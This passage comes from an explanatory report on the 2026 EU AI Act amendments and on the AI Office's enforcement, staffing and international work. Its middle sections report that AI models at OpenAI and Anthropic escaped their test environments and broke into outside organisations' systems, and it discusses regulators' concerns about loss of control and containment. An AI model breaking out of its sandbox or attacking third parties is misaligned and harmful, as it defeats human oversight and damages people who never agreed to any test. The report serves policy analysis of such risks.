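The amendments go furthest where the AI Act overlaps with sector laws. Most high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* points out that this moves the protection without dropping it. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission can switch off particular AI Act duties where the sector law protects people equally well. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of a "safety component" to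 exclude AI that merely assists users or improves performance. This is close to what Mazzini recommended, but it covers only physical products, so AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring stays under the general law.

Small companies gained less. The EU extended some of their existing relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, but created no exemption by size. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the simpler route leaves many substantive requirements in place. The EU also softened the staff training rule for companies of every size, which must now support their employees' AI literacy rather than ensure it.

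The EU moved away from Mazzini's position on bans. *AI Act*, the European Commission's web page on the law, still lists emotion recognition at work and in education as a prohibited practice, and the number of prohibited practices has risen from eight to nine. The amendments do address his worry about bias testing by letting more developers, as well as companies that use AI systems, process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

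The duties on general-purpose models, the part of the law Mazzini thought legislators had rushed, stayed on their original schedule. The AI Office even gained powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

Mazzini had asked the EU to stop or rework the law, but its main change to the high-risk rules was to delay them. Raposo, who considers those rules excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Erixon had warned in 2025 that a pause of one or two years would be too short to improve Europe's position in AI. The delay does have a more modest use in giving companies finished standards before they must comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

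## How has the AI Office handled the risks of the most advanced models?

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems but kept to its timetable for general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Office first worked with companies through a voluntary code. By early December 2026 it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, and the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

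### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives few details of how to do it. The Code of Practice of July 2025 provides those details. Sioli told CSIS that the Commission appointed 17 outside experts to write it, and that the Commission and the member states then endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies' safety commitments include reassessing risks after a serious incident, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

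By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties as those that do. Sioli compared the Code to a checklist that lets her staff see quickly whether a signatory complies. Other companies must demonstrate compliance in their own way and answer more questions, though she said there was nothing "particularly unfriendly" about this. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that under the Commission's guidelines, too, signatories get more trust and other companies can expect more information requests.

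This saves work for a small office, but a signature only shows what a company intends to do. OpenAI signed, but Soares reports that Brussels has acknowledged that the company failed to submit a required report on an incident in May 2026. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 also have until the summer of 2027 to comply with the duties.

### The powers since August 2026

Christoph describes three powers that the Office can use in sequence:

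1. It can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
2. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model, which can include its source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

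The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model. The Office can settle a case without a fine by negotiating commitments that the Commission makes legally binding.

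A fine would take time under the procedure set out in an implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the provider's rights, which include seeing the file and replying in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings.

The scientific advisers who can raise an alert are the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel. The Office has also opened confidential channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

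### From general questions to two investigations

The AI Office first used its power to request information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, describes the Office's earlier supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. With these requests, the Office expected companies to have their documentation ready, and it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

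In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before the new powers began, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The talks did not settle the matter. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run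 in environments they cannot break out of.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the AI Office was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

If the AI Office opened proceedings by January, it would be moving about as fast as the Commission did in enforcing the Digital Services Act. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's rules taking effect for the largest platforms, but issued no fines in the first year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, still finds enforcement of the AI Act too weak. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that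 the Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. In 2025 Sioli cited this exemption as one reason the Act would not hold back innovation. A year later the exemption became the main legal obstacle to acting on the two incidents.

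Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly applies. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

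The Commission gave Soares a broader argument, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This is hard to reconcile with the official's answer. Duties that begin with pre-training apply whether or not a model escapes. But if testing is exempt, damage in the EU does not obviously turn a test model into a product on the market.

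The Commission's case is probably strongest when a company later sells the model in the EU, because the Office can then ask how the company managed the model's risks during development. The case is weakest when the company never releases the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

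The difficulty comes from the Act's origins in product-safety law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that concepts such as "placing on the market" leave it unclear how the Office can deal with unreleased models. Unlike a lift that fails in the manufacturer's test tower, an AI agent with internet access can do damage outside the company long before it is sold.

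Even if the Office won the legal argument, it might not have an effective remedy. A recall from the EU market would not stop an American company from running the model on its own computers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also warns that a company can shut down one model and carry on with another. He wants regulators to specify the precautions they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

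### How many people work on this?

The AI safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment in December 2025. During those 18 months the outside experts finished the Code of Practice and the duties on general-purpose models took effect.

The Office as a whole kept growing, but more slowly than planned. According to Transformer, it had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 a Commission official put the total at 145, Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

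Published figures for the safety unit differ slightly:

- More than 40 people, the majority with technical backgrounds, in a reply that Virkkunen gave Parliament in June 2026. Pisonero Hernández covered it in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
- 36 people on 28 July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
- 38 people on 30 July, according to the official who spoke to Soares.

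Departures, or different ways of counting temporary staff, could explain the gap. The official's figure of 38 is the most useful because it came with a full breakdown, including 34 people in the regulation and compliance unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for the two units, one fewer than the official's figures add up to. About half of the Office's staff therefore work in the two of its six units that deal mainly with rules and risks.

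The AI Office will probably get more staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 extra staff as a new team, but the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. These are probably the roughly 40 posts that the Commission advertised that summer. *L'AI Office si rafforza* (De Biase, 2026) notes that the Commission was looking for engineers, lawyers, social scientists, and forecasters who can model competition between companies. If the Commission fills every post, the two units will have about 110 people, whereas Voss had called for at least 200.

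### Why is the British institute larger?

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. The institute has no AI law to enforce, so its closest counterpart in the Office is the safety unit, which is about a sixth of the institute's size.

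People who follow the Office gave Transformer several explanations, including pay. Recent job advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. The British institute can't match those companies either, but it can pay more than the usual civil service rates.

Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British institute, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy.

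The third explanation is nationality. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces informal pressure to balance hires across the 27 member states. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. The citizenship rule is probably the hardest for the Office to work around, because many European specialists have already moved to the United States or London. At least two of the Office's staff left for the British institute in 2025.

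These explanations fit the shortage of engineers better than the delay in appointing a head of unit. Delescluse was already a Commission official with two decades of experience in digital policy, so neither the salary nor the nationality rule prevented the Commission from appointing him earlier. The Commission may have spent a long time looking for someone with a stronger technical background, but it has not explained the delay.

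### What Sioli and Heikkilä mean by safety

Sioli defines responsible AI more broadly than many people who work on catastrophic risk. When CSIS asked her about China's plan for global AI governance, she said developers should protect personal data and respect copyright as well as make models safe from "biological or nuclear impacts". She wanted international talks to cover data protection and copyright too.

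This is consistent with the law she enforces, which gives every provider of a general-purpose model copyright duties but only some of them safety duties. It also means her staff must divide their time. The requests of August 2026 covered copyright as well as security, though two leading developers had lost control of models in testing that summer.

Heikkilä, the Office's adviser on international affairs, defends regulation as a way to encourage adoption. At a United Nations event in 2024, he called trust "the sine qua non for uptake" and said that there are no benefits without uptake, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. He also stressed that the Office's scope is much broader than that of safety institutes in other countries, because it also covers research, innovation, deployment and international relations. He made the Act sound stricter than it is by saying that independent bodies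 check high-risk systems before sale. Sioli acknowledges that most providers assess their own systems.

The argument from trust works well for products people choose to use. A hospital may refuse to buy diagnostic software it doubts, so good rules can help the developer as well as the patient. The argument is much weaker for the incidents of 2026, whose victims were outside organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. Protecting them would matter even if it did nothing for the uptake of AI. The Commission recognises this kind of danger in its statement on enforcement, which lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that providers must address.

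### Safety work with other countries

Heikkilä's post exists because most of the companies the Office supervises are based abroad. The main technical forum is a network of government bodies that test advanced AI. Its members, which include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, test models together, for example in different languages, and exchange methods. Sioli said in 2025 that cooperation with the United States had been closest in this network.

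The network used to have "safety institutes" in its name. After the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no power over companies, but joint testing lets the Office draw on the experience of larger teams. The Office, for its part, has legal powers that the British institute lacks.

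The EU also takes part in G7 talks on AI. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that is open to countries outside Europe. Some of the Office's other international work has little to do with safety in the narrow sense. Sioli described a project to give poorer countries algorithms for detecting cancer and managing disasters, which they could retrain on local data.

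In 2026 the EU backed a more ambitious plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway proposed it and 20 other countries signed on, according to Uuk. Virkkunen promised to keep pursuing an international agreement despite American opposition. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, may well stay out, since President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

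The incidents also led the Office to consult its own scientists. The European Commission says the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts were worried about poor security at leading laboratories and feared that many incidents go unreported.

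### Should the same directorate promote and police AI?

Colleagues who fund AI research and talk to companies could give the safety staff expertise and access that a separate regulator would lack. The new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, supports both the Office's work on innovation and adoption and the testing of models.

So far there is little evidence for this benefit. Some of the safety unit's best-known specialists came from outside: Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Outsiders also wrote the Code and sit on the Scientific Panel. Through good relations with OpenAI and Anthropic, the Office obtained documents that it considered inadequate. It then had to rely on legal powers that an independent agency could have used just as well.

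Critics can argue instead that safety becomes one priority among several. The 18 months without a head of safety fit this view, and so do people's hopes for the Office. De Biase, for example, welcomes its recruitment drive and also expects it to help Europe produce leading AI companies. Yet by 2026 half the staff worked in the two units that handle rules and risks, all the new posts were for those units, and the Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. The UK also created its institute inside a government department that promotes AI, and the institute still grew quickly.

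Pressure from above may be a bigger problem than the directorate's other work. The commissioners decide on fines, and they have to consider trade and competitiveness. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An independent agency would be better protected from such threats than a Commission directorate, whatever other work the directorate did.

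OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the inquiries into them do not show whether the Office would be as strict with a European developer such as Mistral.
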